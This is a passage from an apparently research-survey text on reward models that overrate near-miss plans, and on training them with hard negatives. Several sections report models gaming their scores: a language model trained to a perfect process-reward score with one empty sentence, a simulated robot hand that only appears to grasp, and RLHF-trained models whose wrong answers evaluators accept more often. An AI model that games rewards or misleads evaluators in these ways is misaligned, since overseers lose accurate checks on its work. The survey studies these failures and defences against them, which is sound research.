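Another experiment comes closer to showing a consistent error. Zawalski and colleagues trained planners to solve the Rubik's Cube on a mixture of solutions from four sources, including a beginner's method that needs 150 to 200 moves and a program that usually needs 20 to 40. Most scrambled cubes have a solution of 20 to 26 moves, but the resulting value function's estimates ranged from 14 to 90. When a cube began to show the layers that the beginner's method builds, the estimate jumped to nearly 100, because that pattern usually came before a long solution in the training data.

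A planner's position would therefore appear to get worse for tens of moves while it made real progress with the beginner's method. Planners that searched one move at a time usually failed to get past this stretch because earlier, scrambled positions looked closer to the goal. The subgoal planners could cross 30 moves in as few as five subgoals. When Zawalski and colleagues trained on the beginner's method alone, best-first search did about as well as the best subgoal planner. The subgoal planners' advantage therefore seems to have come from the faulty values, not the length of the solutions.

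Subgoals fail when they are too far ahead. In Sokoban, the planner with 8-move subgoals beat the single-move planners on familiar boards, but its performance collapsed on boards with unfamiliar layouts. The further ahead a generator has to predict, the more likely it is to propose a position that the player can't reach. For a parcel planner, "the parcel is in room 12" is a useless subgoal if the low-level planner can't work out how to unlock the door.

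### A reward model that improved agents' plans

Learned scores have also made planners better. *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models for agents without human labels. One language model explored an environment, and a second wrote a task description that fitted what the first had done. The second model also produced a similar run that failed the task. The reward model, which had 3 billion parameters and could read text and screenshots, learned from these pairs of runs using the Bradley-Terry loss. It scored whole runs, including what the environment showed the agent after each action.

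The agents worked in three environments: WebShop, a simulated online shop; ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments; and the Game of 24. They could try at most 10 runs per task, or 100 in the Game of 24. The table gives each agent's average score across the three environments.

| Agent | No reward model | Best-of-N selection | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 37.5 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
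| Llama 8B | 28.9 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| Phi 3.8B | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

Every agent's average score improved under both methods, but the gains varied widely between tasks. With tree search, Llama 70B went from 6% to 24% in the Game of 24 but only from 57.2 to 58.2 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the much stronger GPT-4o made five attempts at each task, and choosing among them by score raised its success rate from 82% to 84% on one set of tasks and from 90% to 95% on another.

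The Game of 24 and ALFWorld results are the most useful for judging near-misses, because a task there counts only if the agent completes it. WebShop gives partial credit. In one example, buying a toothpaste that met every requirement except "fluoride free" earned 0.75 out of 1. An agent can raise its WebShop average by replacing poor purchases with near-misses, without making more correct ones.

The reward model preferred a run that bought the wrong toothpaste to one that bought the right one. According to Chen and colleagues, the most common failure was of this kind, where the reward model overlooked one of several conditions in an instruction. In a ScienceWorld task, it couldn't tell whether a dragonfly or a chipmunk has the shorter life. Chen and colleagues don't give counts for these errors, so the examples show that near-misses still got through but not how often.

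Chen and colleagues also tried several weaker reward models on ScienceWorld. The scores below are for familiar tasks, with best-of-10 selection unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Reward model | Llama 70B as the agent | Phi 3.8B as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None, one randomly sampled run | 53.9 | 10.0 |
| None, always the most probable output | 57.2 | 9.5 |
| Standard (3 billion parameters, trained on pairs) | 57.3 | 20.0 |
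| Larger version (13 billion parameters) | 61.2 | 19.5 |
| Standard, with 1/25 of the training data | 50.6 | 13.9 |
| Standard, trained to label single runs instead of pairs | 47.2 | 17.7 |
| A different 13-billion-parameter model | 44.3 | 16.7 |

Each of these reward models helped the weak agent. For the strong agent, using any of the last three to choose among just ten runs gave worse results than picking a run at random. This may be because most of the weak agent's runs failed badly, and even a poor reward model can reject those. The strong agent's runs were mostly decent, so the reward model had to make finer distinctions. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the theory that near-misses matter more as gross failures become rarer. It also means that a reward model that works today could make results worse once the planner is upgraded.

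With Phi 3.8B as the agent and best-of-10 selection, the standard reward model reached 20.0 on the familiar ScienceWorld tasks, while a prompted Llama 70B, about 20 times its size, reached 16.0. Training on pairs from the environment evidently taught the reward model something that the larger model's general ability didn't supply.

These gains are probably an upper estimate for a planner that has to choose before acting. The agents ran in a simulated environment, and the reward model received the results. To get the same help, a robot would have to deliver the parcel several times or use a good simulator. The results also don't show what would happen with a thousand runs per task instead of ten.

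### Training a language model to score well

Tiwari and colleagues tested what happens when a language model learns only from a process reward model's scores. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, with reinforcement learning on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. They used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy.

The experiments used two public reward models with different definitions of a good solution. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success after each step, so a solution's score was the score of its last step. Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, so a solution's score was its lowest step score.

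| Reward model used for training | Score by the end | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | above 0.8, from about 0.1 | 3–4% at its peak |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 within the first 100 training steps | 0% |

The paper's summary reports these together as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but only the Qwen run scored above 0.9, and its accuracy was zero.

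By the end of that run, the language model answered every problem with a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mathematics, so it contains no wrong step, and its lowest step score is perfect. The half-finished parcel plan tied with the valid one under the minimum score because of the same weakness. Training produced the extreme case, equivalent to a parcel plan that consists only of "Let's deliver this parcel carefully".

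The Skywork run produced long, elaborate solutions that were wrong. To measure how much of their score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model's solutions to a new set of problems, from AIME 2025, reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions had scored 0.246, so the wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%.

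The other 57% of the gain survived the rewording, but it may not reflect better reasoning, since the trained model still got almost every training problem wrong. Some of it could come from solutions that were close to correct and some from mathematical content that only looked relevant, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The choice of problems also made a bad outcome more likely. When a model can solve hardly any of the problems, nearly every solution that training can reinforce is wrong. The same reward models might have led to real improvement on easier problems. A planner would face a similar difficulty on a task where valid plans are extremely rare.

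A reward model can be good at catching near-misses but bad at catching empty or merely fluent answers. The Qwen reward model gave full marks to a sentence with no mathematics in it, yet it penalized near-misses heavily in a separate test. In that test, Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question and left the solution alone, so that it correctly solved a slightly different problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Qwen model's score fell by 0.85 on average, while a larger Skywork model's score fell by only 0.45.

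For planners, an empty answer is easier to block than the wrong-key plan, because a simple rule can reject any plan without a delivery step. The wrong-key plan would pass, since it includes that step and everything else such a rule might check for.

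## Studies of people judging plans and nearly correct work

A person might miss the error in the wrong-key plan as easily as a simple rule does. Many reward models learn from human comparisons, so if people accept almost-correct plans, a model that perfectly matches their judgments will accept them too.

### A grasp that only looked like one

In *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 post, OpenAI described training simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. About 900 choices were enough to teach one robot a backflip, which is hard to specify but easy to judge. Another robot was meant to grasp objects but put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

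The hand was in the right place in two dimensions but not in depth. The judges saw only the video, and from the camera's position they couldn't tell this from a real grasp, so their choices trained the reward model to reward the appearance of a grasp. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the judges to estimate depth.

### The plans people prefer and the plans that help them

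*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell which of two written plans will be more useful. In Planorama, an interface built for the study, 126 users answered 300 multi-step questions, half school mathematics and half trivia. Language models had written two plans for each question. Users picked the plan they thought would help more, or declared a tie. They then received one of the two plans at random and followed it step by step, with a calculator or web search and a limit of 180 seconds. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 plan executions.

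The random assignment let Balepur and colleagues measure helpfulness separately from preference. A plan was helpful if the people who followed it answered correctly on their first try and did so quickly. Since different people followed the two plans, the analysis had to allow for differences in skill. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates each person's skill s and the difficulty d of each combination of question and plan:

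P(correct on the first try) = sigmoid(k × (s − d))

The number k measures how sharply the item separates skilled people from less skilled ones. A similar formula applies to the time people take to answer correctly. For each question, the plan with the lower difficulty counts as the more helpful of the two.

The table shows how often different predictors picked the plan that was more helpful to users. Guessing would score 50%.

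| Predictor | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six public reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| A GPT-4o agent that carried out both plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With 150 questions in each column, the standard error is about 4 points, so the users' results are consistent with guessing. But each plan had only about seven executions, so the measure of helpfulness is noisy too. If two plans are equally good, which one comes out ahead is down to chance, and no predictor can beat 50% on that pair. In a second comparison, which doesn't have this weakness, users were about as fast and accurate with a plan they had preferred as with one they had rejected.

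The reward models matched users' preferences in 53% to 67% of the pairs, more often than they picked the helpful plan. They correctly predicted which plan would help the GPT-4o agent 35% to 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. In trivia, this may be partly because the reward models and the GPT-4o judge tended to favour plans with more steps, while the agent did better with fewer.

Balepur and colleagues also checked how well five surface features of plans predicted preference and helpfulness. Users tended to prefer plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. They also liked plans that repeated words from the question in trivia, and plans with less varied wording in mathematics. The five features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences and 37% to 58% in the models' preferences, but no more than about 5% of the variation in helpfulness. Users' preference for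 shorter plans was partly justified, since these plans did help them with trivia.

In at least one pair, a clear near-miss, every user chose a neatly structured mathematics plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan with a redundant last step to round the result. Most of the unhelpful plans weren't like this. Balepur and colleagues had checked the plans by hand, and when they examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most errors came from carrying out a valid step badly. One user, for example, counted six letters in "Jessica". Planorama is therefore better evidence that people can't predict which plan will work for them than that they overlook a wrong step.

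### Trust in flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an assistant running on GPT-3.5 wrote plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three had known flaws. The 248 participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The table covers the 63 participants who could neither edit the plans nor intervene while the assistant carried them out.

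| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

The currency plan is much like the wrong-key plan. It put both exchanges in a single step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so one exchange never happened. The Japan plan failed because the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all tasks and groups, the correlation between trust and plan quality was only 0.056.

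Letting other participants edit the plans raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but made the alarm plans worse. A tutorial had explained the limit of one action per step, though participants could easily have forgotten it. Each participant saw only one plan per task. A flaw might be easier to spot in the side-by-side comparisons that reward models usually learn from, although the pair with the rounding step suggests that comparison doesn't always help.

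### Did training teach models to mislead people?

The plans people judged in these studies came from language models that hadn't been trained against a score for the task. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens after such training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model against a reward model that imitates human judgments.

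In the first task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The wrong answer was the most tempting one available. The 35 evaluators could read the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, and they could write and run their own tests. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong work, counting only problems that the language model got wrong both before and after training.

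| Task and source of the reward | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's work after it was trained, but the work was barely more correct. They used the full three minutes on the questions and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they hadn't become lazier. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

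Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on how much this shows about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the text the questions were about. The language model saw only the beginning, which in roughly 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer, so it could only learn to give answers that sounded right.

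Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and they gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the programming task.

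Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they withheld the text from the task-specific reward model to imitate judges who don't have time to check a long source, and that cutting inputs is common in practice. The critics also found some cut inputs in the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

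The study is now weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people, but it is better evidence of what can happen when a reward model lacks the information that determines success. The critique also doesn't account for the false-positive rates before training, when evaluators with time limits already accepted about 30% of the wrong programs and more than 40% of the wrong answers.

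### People checking agents' work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they read the usual log of steps and summaries. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy. This is discouraging, because listing the requirements seems an obvious way to help people notice such errors.

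People may miss such errors partly because they don't read everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they check agents' work with spot checks and rules of thumb. A judge who reads three randomly chosen steps of the ten-step parcel plan has a 30% chance of reading the one with the wrong key. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of fluent answers skimmed for keywords and filled in gaps. Their scores stayed mostly positive even when the answers contradicted themselves.

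Judges may also be unable to say which of their labels to distrust. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users could describe paying less attention to an agent's work but might not notice it while it was happening.

### Wrong labels and wrong generalisation

A reward model can overrate a near-miss because the judges were fooled into mislabelling it, or because the model generalises badly from correct labels. Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that help to distinguish these faults: whether the work is correct, how people rate it, and how the reward model scores it. Label error is a gap between correctness and people's ratings, and model error is a gap between those ratings and the reward model's scores.

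The false grasp was a label error. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well language models grade university-level proofs, gives an example in which the human judgment was sound. A proof about a graph didn't state that the graph must be connected, and the human expert gave it half marks. GPT-5.2 Pro noticed the same flaw. But the language-model judges in the test often identified a serious flaw and still gave generous partial credit. These judges hadn't trained on the experts' grades, so this shows only that a model's score can be wrong where a person's is right.

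Hard negatives can fix model error. Suppose judges reliably prefer the right-key plan, but the training data contains so few pairs of right-key and wrong-key plans that the reward model never learns to use room numbers. Another 10,000 pairs of valid plans and near-misses, labelled by the same judges, would supply the missing examples. This works only if the reward model's input contains the deciding fact, which was missing in the earlier spoon-feeding experiment and in the question task.

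The effect of label errors depends on how judges make them. Suppose judges read 40% of the pairs carefully and guess on the rest, so they label 70% correctly. Bradley-Terry training on enough of these labels gives the valid plan a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. This lead is too small, but the order is right, so more pairs from the same judges still help.

If these judges instead choose the near-miss whenever they skim, perhaps because the valid plan contains a step that looks redundant, only 40% of their labels are correct, and the best-fitting lead is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. They would label the wrong-key plan as better in 6,000 of 10,000 new hard negatives, so training on more data of this kind would make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

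A test set labelled by the same judges would hide the problem. A reward model that always chose the near-miss would score 60% on it, while one that always chose the valid plan would score 40%. To detect label error, developers need to verify a sample of the labels with an exact check, or with judges who have more time or better information. If the labels are correct and the reward model's choices differ from them on new pairs, the error comes from the model.

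Planorama hints that these faults can occur separately. Among the six reward models, Skywork's was the best at predicting users' preferences in mathematics, at 66.7%, and the worst at predicting which plan helped them, at 51.3%. Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, matched only 54.0% of the preferences but picked the helpful plan 60.0% of the time. With 150 questions, the difference could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if models that imitate the judges more closely also copy more of their mistakes.

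## Training reward models on hard negatives: methods and measured gains

If judges label near-misses correctly but a reward model still scores them too high, the obvious remedy is to train the model on more near-misses. This idea is much older than reward models. Patrick Winston's *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples* (1970) describes programs that learn concepts from scenes of toy blocks, including near-misses.

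### What one near miss teaches

The best-known of these concepts is the arch, two upright blocks with a third across the top. Once the program has a description of an arch, the teacher shows it the same blocks with the top one lying on the ground. This isn't an arch, and the only difference is that nothing holds up the third block, so the program learns that an arch needs that support. In the next near miss the uprights touch, and the program learns that they mustn't. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15* stresses that the learner gets something definite from one example, without 10,000 trials. A random pile of blocks would teach much less, because it differs from an arch in many ways and the program couldn't tell which mattered.

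The right-key and wrong-key plans make the same kind of pair. Suppose a reward model adds up three weighted features of a plan: whether it includes a delivery, how many steps it has, and whether the key matches the door. Bradley-Terry training changes each weight in proportion to how much the two plans differ on that feature. Comparing the valid plan with the one that stops after step 5 changes the weights for delivery and length, but not the weight for the key, because both plans take the right key. The right-key and wrong-key plans differ only in the key, so comparing them changes only that weight.

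A reward model has a harder task than Winston's program, which was given descriptions that already included relations such as support. From one pair of plans, a reward model could just as easily learn that 12 is a better number than 13. A second pair, for a parcel addressed to room 13, would correct this. Xie and colleagues also found that pairs with very similar internal states produce weak updates, so a reward model will usually need many pairs where Winston's program needed one.

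Computer-vision researchers later automated the search for such examples and called it hard-negative mining. They ran a pedestrian detector on photographs without pedestrians, added its false alarms to the training data, and retrained it. Methods for reward models differ mainly in where the failing examples come from, which determines which mistakes each method can correct.

### Convincing wrong answers for people to label

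In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used a form of hard-negative mining to train a process reward model for competition mathematics. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions, written by a version of GPT-4, to 12,000 problems. The team chose *convincing wrong answers* for labeling because labels on obvious errors would have improved the reward model little. These solutions reached the wrong final answer but got high scores from the current reward model, so the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. The team retrained the model several times as new labels arrived.

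For the parcel task, a planner could write 1,000 plans and a simulator could remove those that deliver the parcel. People would then look for the mistake in the highest-scoring remaining plans, many of which would probably use the wrong key.

The finished process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues compared it with an outcome reward model trained on 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, and the process reward model's lead grew as the two had more solutions to choose from. When choosing among 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time and the outcome reward model 63.8%. But the models also differed in the kind and amount of training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the convincing wrong answers contributed.

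Paying people to label a second large dataset of randomly chosen solutions would have been too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which their large reward model replaced the human labellers. A small model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. They built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the wrong answers it rated highest and 20% were the highest-rated of the rest. They compared the resulting reward models with ones trained on random solutions, using best-of-500 selection as the test, and estimated that choosing solutions this way made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

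This is good evidence because the test was a search and both sets of labels came from the same source. However, the chosen sets probably had a different share of wrong answers from the random ones, which could account for some of the gain. The labeller was also a model, so the labels weren't affected by skimming or tiredness, as people's can be. People may well make more mistakes on convincing errors than on obvious ones, which would reduce the advantage.

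The reward model trained on the largest set, with 200 of the 1,000 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because the set had too little variety. As more labels came in, the team also retrained the small model that chose the solutions, but this made the process unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the final reward models were no better.

### Later steps moved forward

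In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) made new hard negatives from PRM800K without new labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on such data to judge one step at a time learns to approve too often. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen reward model accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, which tests whether reward models detect faulty steps.

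The PRISM method trains the Qwen model on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same partial plan. It uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to steps instead of whole plans.

If, for example, a right step scores 0.85 and an almost-right step scores 0.80, the usual loss for single steps treats the 0.80 as a large error and pushes it towards 0, although the two steps share most of their reasoning. A pairwise loss avoids this because it only tries to widen the gap of 0.05, called the margin.

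The human labels provided about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took a later step from the same solution and treated it as a wrong next step, a technique they call temporal lookahead. For example, the final root of a quadratic equation may be correct, but it doesn't belong before the working that leads to it. The technique brought the total to about 220,000 pairs.

In the parcel plan, the right step after reaching the caretaker's office is "Take the key to room 12", and a lookahead negative might be "Turn the key in the lock". This could teach the reward model that the robot needs a key before it can unlock a door, but not which key it needs. The order of steps can also be more flexible in a plan than in a calculation. If the robot had parcels for two rooms, it could deliver either one first, but lookahead would label it a mistake to start with the delivery that the plan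 lists second.

Training follows a curriculum, starting with large-margin pairs and moving on to closer ones. Agrawal and colleagues discarded every pair that the reward model ranked in the wrong order because they considered them too hard to learn from reliably. The main experiment used 132,000 pairs, all with margins of at least 0.1. The discarded pairs may include some of the near-misses most likely to mislead a search, so the method seems better at strengthening correct rankings than at reversing wrong ones.

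The table shows how different versions of the training affected results on PRMBench.

| Training added to the Qwen model | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Pairwise loss and curriculum, 12,000 pairs | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Single-step loss, 132,000 pairs with lookahead | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss and curriculum, 132,000 pairs with lookahead (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

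Lookahead negatives had little effect when combined with the single-step loss. With the pairwise loss and the curriculum, adding them cut the false-positive rate from 60.6% to 47.1%, but it also made the training set 11 times larger, so it is unclear whether the kind of negative or the amount of data caused the drop.

PRISM also rejected three times as many right steps as the original model. The ratio of the acceptance rate for right steps to the rate for wrong steps rose from 1.38 to 1.85, which raises the odds that an accepted step is right by about a third. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model locates the first error, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the average F1 over four problem sets fell from 73.0 to 72.3.

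Agrawal and colleagues consider the trade worthwhile because of a theorem about best-of-N selection. The theorem assumes that the reward model simply accepts or rejects each candidate. Even with unlimited candidates, the success rate then can't exceed the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If 10% of candidates are correct and the model accepts all of those and 20% of the wrong ones, the limit is 36%. Success can approach 100% only if the model never accepts a wrong candidate, in which case rejecting some correct ones only slows the search. Otherwise, false negatives lower the limit too. In the example, false positives matter more, but also rejecting one in eight correct candidates would lower the limit from 36% to 33%.

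### Robot videos with a different instruction

Robot datasets contain few failures because people mostly record demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove becomes a partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short while keeping the original instruction.

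Changing the instruction helps in the parcel task because the reward model has to compare the plan with the request. The same ten steps are right for room 12 and wrong for room 13, so the model can't separate the two cases by length, fluency or anything else in the plan alone. The mismatched request is still a coarser failure than the wrong key, because the plan for room 12 takes a key that fits its door. Cutting the video short produces unfinished attempts, like the plan that stops after step 5.

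Lee and colleagues scored each attempt by its final state:

1. Nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. There is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
3. There is good progress, but the result violates a major requirement or several requirements.
4. The result is right except for one minor requirement.
5. The result meets every requirement.

A plan that leaves the parcel on the floor of room 12 instead of on the table would probably score 4. The wrong-key plan leaves the parcel outside a locked door, so it might score 2 or 3. If the delivery must be completed, the planner should therefore accept only plans that score 5.

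A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, described each video, and language models proposed the new instructions. Another automatic check removed examples whose score didn't fit the scale. Lee and colleagues added videos from RoboArena, a collection of successful and unsuccessful real robot attempts that people had scored. They trained two reward models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 scored attempts. People checked all 2,831 test examples.

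RoboReward compares 22 models by how far their scores were from the correct ones on average. The larger RoboReward model had the smallest error, 0.665 points, down from 0.892 before its reward training. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.691 and GPT-5 had 0.811. Newer general models may do better.

Lee and colleagues also retrained the 4-billion-parameter model without some of the artificial failures, which tests more directly what those failures contribute.

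| Training data | Average error, whole benchmark | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None of this data | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without artificial failures made the model worse overall than no training, presumably because it saw too many perfect scores. Adding both kinds of artificial failure cut the error from 1.450 to 0.845, and the changed instructions accounted for the larger part of that reduction. But outside RoboArena, the benchmark's failures were made by the same procedure as the training failures, so some of this gain comes from training on similar examples. On RoboArena, where the failures happened naturally, the artificial ones made no real difference. The model had already trained on natural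 failures from that source, so artificial failures might still help with robots that lack such records.

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) also pairs recorded actions with the wrong instruction, but it controls how wrong the instruction is by setting upper and lower limits on a similarity score. Suppose a recording shows the robot taking the key to room 12. "Water the plants" would be too easy to reject, while "fetch the key for room 12" means the same thing and would produce a false label. The limits are meant to select instructions like "take the key to room 13."

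Kondoh and colleagues created other examples by changing the actions instead of the instruction, or by changing both. When both change, the new actions may suit the new instruction, so they treated these examples as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad instead of labelling them all failures. They used the resulting reward model to train a robot's policy, the part that chooses its actions, and reported the robot's success rate, not the reward model's accuracy.

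### Mistakes found by steering towards them

Another approach uses the reward model's scores to search for its mistakes before a planner finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, tested this on preferences about chatbot answers. To find false positives, they generated answers with a language model trained to prefer bad ones. At each word or word fragment, their method took the most likely continuations and picked one that the reward model scored highly, with a bonus for likely text to keep the answer readable. If the finished bad answer outscored the good one, they added the pair to the training data with the good answer marked as better. They also searched for good answers that scored too low.

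REFORM applied the search to only 5% of the training pairs, the ones the reward model already ranked most confidently. It then retrained the reward model on the original data plus the new pairs. The tests used two datasets, one with 42,537 training pairs and the other with 75,077.

Pathmanathan and Huang then tried to fool the old and new reward models by adding unnecessary length, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting them in capitals. On average the new models lost less accuracy than the old ones, though they did slightly worse on capitals. Accuracy on unchanged answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, drops that small could be noise. In the main comparison, the new model differed from the old one only in the extra pairs and retraining, but the comparison did not include a third model trained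 on the same number of ordinary extra pairs.

The search was no better than simpler methods, such as random changes, at finding false positives, which are the errors that matter most with near-miss plans. It did outperform them at finding good answers with low scores.

The method could work more reliably for a planner than for a chatbot if the planner had a simulator. Pathmanathan and Huang had to assume that their badly trained language model wrote bad answers, and they used another language model to check how often it did. In the parcel task, the search could steer the planner towards plans with high scores, and the simulator would identify the ones that fail. The search would find the wrong-key plan only if the planner considered "13" a likely continuation and the reward model scored it well.

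### States that a planner imagines or reaches

Reinforcement learning researchers had already considered training reward models on the situations a planner produces. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studied a planner that learns its own simulator. If the simulator is imperfect, the planner will produce situations that never occur in reality, and ordinary training data contains no information about how to score them.

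His method takes the same actions in the real environment and in the simulator. It then trains the reward model to look at the imagined situation and predict the reward that the real one produced. Talvitie proved, for environments without randomness and test actions chosen without looking at the situation, that

average error in a plan's value ≤ Σ γ^(t−1) × average |R(real) − R̂(imagined)|

The sum runs over the steps t of the plan. R(real) is the reward received at that step, and R̂(imagined) is the reward that the reward model predicts from the simulator's imagined situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less. This bound can be low even if the imagined situation is wrong, as long as the reward model predicts the right reward from it.

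One test of the method used a version of a simple shooting game in which the simulator couldn't draw explosions properly. A handwritten reward function that was perfect in the real game recognized only properly drawn explosions, so planning with it led to very poor play. With a reward model trained on screens generated by the simulator, the planner played about as well as one with a perfect simulator. The handwritten function's main error was missing real successes, so the experiment doesn't test false positives directly.

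But the same training could correct them. Suppose a language model imagines that the door opens whichever key the robot uses. If the real robot takes the same steps and the door stays shut, the reward model can learn to give a low score to an imagined open door when the robot holds the key to room 13. It can learn this only if the imagined situation includes the key's number.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) addresses the related problem of learning a reward from examples of the desired final state, without complete demonstrations. For the parcel, these examples could be photographs of parcels on tables in the correct rooms. A reward model can't learn what failure looks like from photographs of success alone. The states that the robot visits during training are a convenient source of negatives, since they include any that it has learned to reach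 because they score too high. But once the robot starts succeeding, its successes will be mislabelled as failures unless they are removed.

### Step labels from formal planning problems

Formal planning problems offer a way to label steps without people or repeated attempts by a language model. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, which states exactly what each action requires and changes. Their dataset contains 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems in 11 settings, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. A planning program finds an optimal plan for each problem. At every point along it, the method samples random actions and scores them by rule:

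| What the action does | Score |
|---|---|
| It can't be carried out | 0 |
| It leads to a dead end | 0.25 |
| It makes the best remaining plan return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| It is possible but not part of any optimal plan | 0.75 |
| It belongs to an optimal plan | 1 |

These labels place the parcel mistake at step 3, before the robot reaches the door. If the caretaker's office closes as soon as the robot leaves and the robot can carry only one key, leaving with the key to room 13 leads to a dead end and scores 0.25. If the robot notices its mistake at the board and has to put the key back, taking it scores 0.5. If the robot can carry two keys, it can also take the right one, so taking the wrong one first might score 0.75. Like Monte Carlo labels, these scores don't measure the quality of the ten-step plan as written.

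The order of the bottom two scores is also debatable. An impossible action scores lower than one that permanently ruins the task, even though attempting the impossible action might do no damage.

Many of the random actions could be hard negatives, although they weren't selected for that purpose. If the caretaker's board holds 20 keys, 19 choices are wrong and look almost identical to the right one. After scoring the alternatives, however, the method always continues with the optimal action, so the training data includes mistakes but not the steps that follow them. A reward model that failed to detect the wrong key at step 3 would have little training in detecting the problem at step 6.

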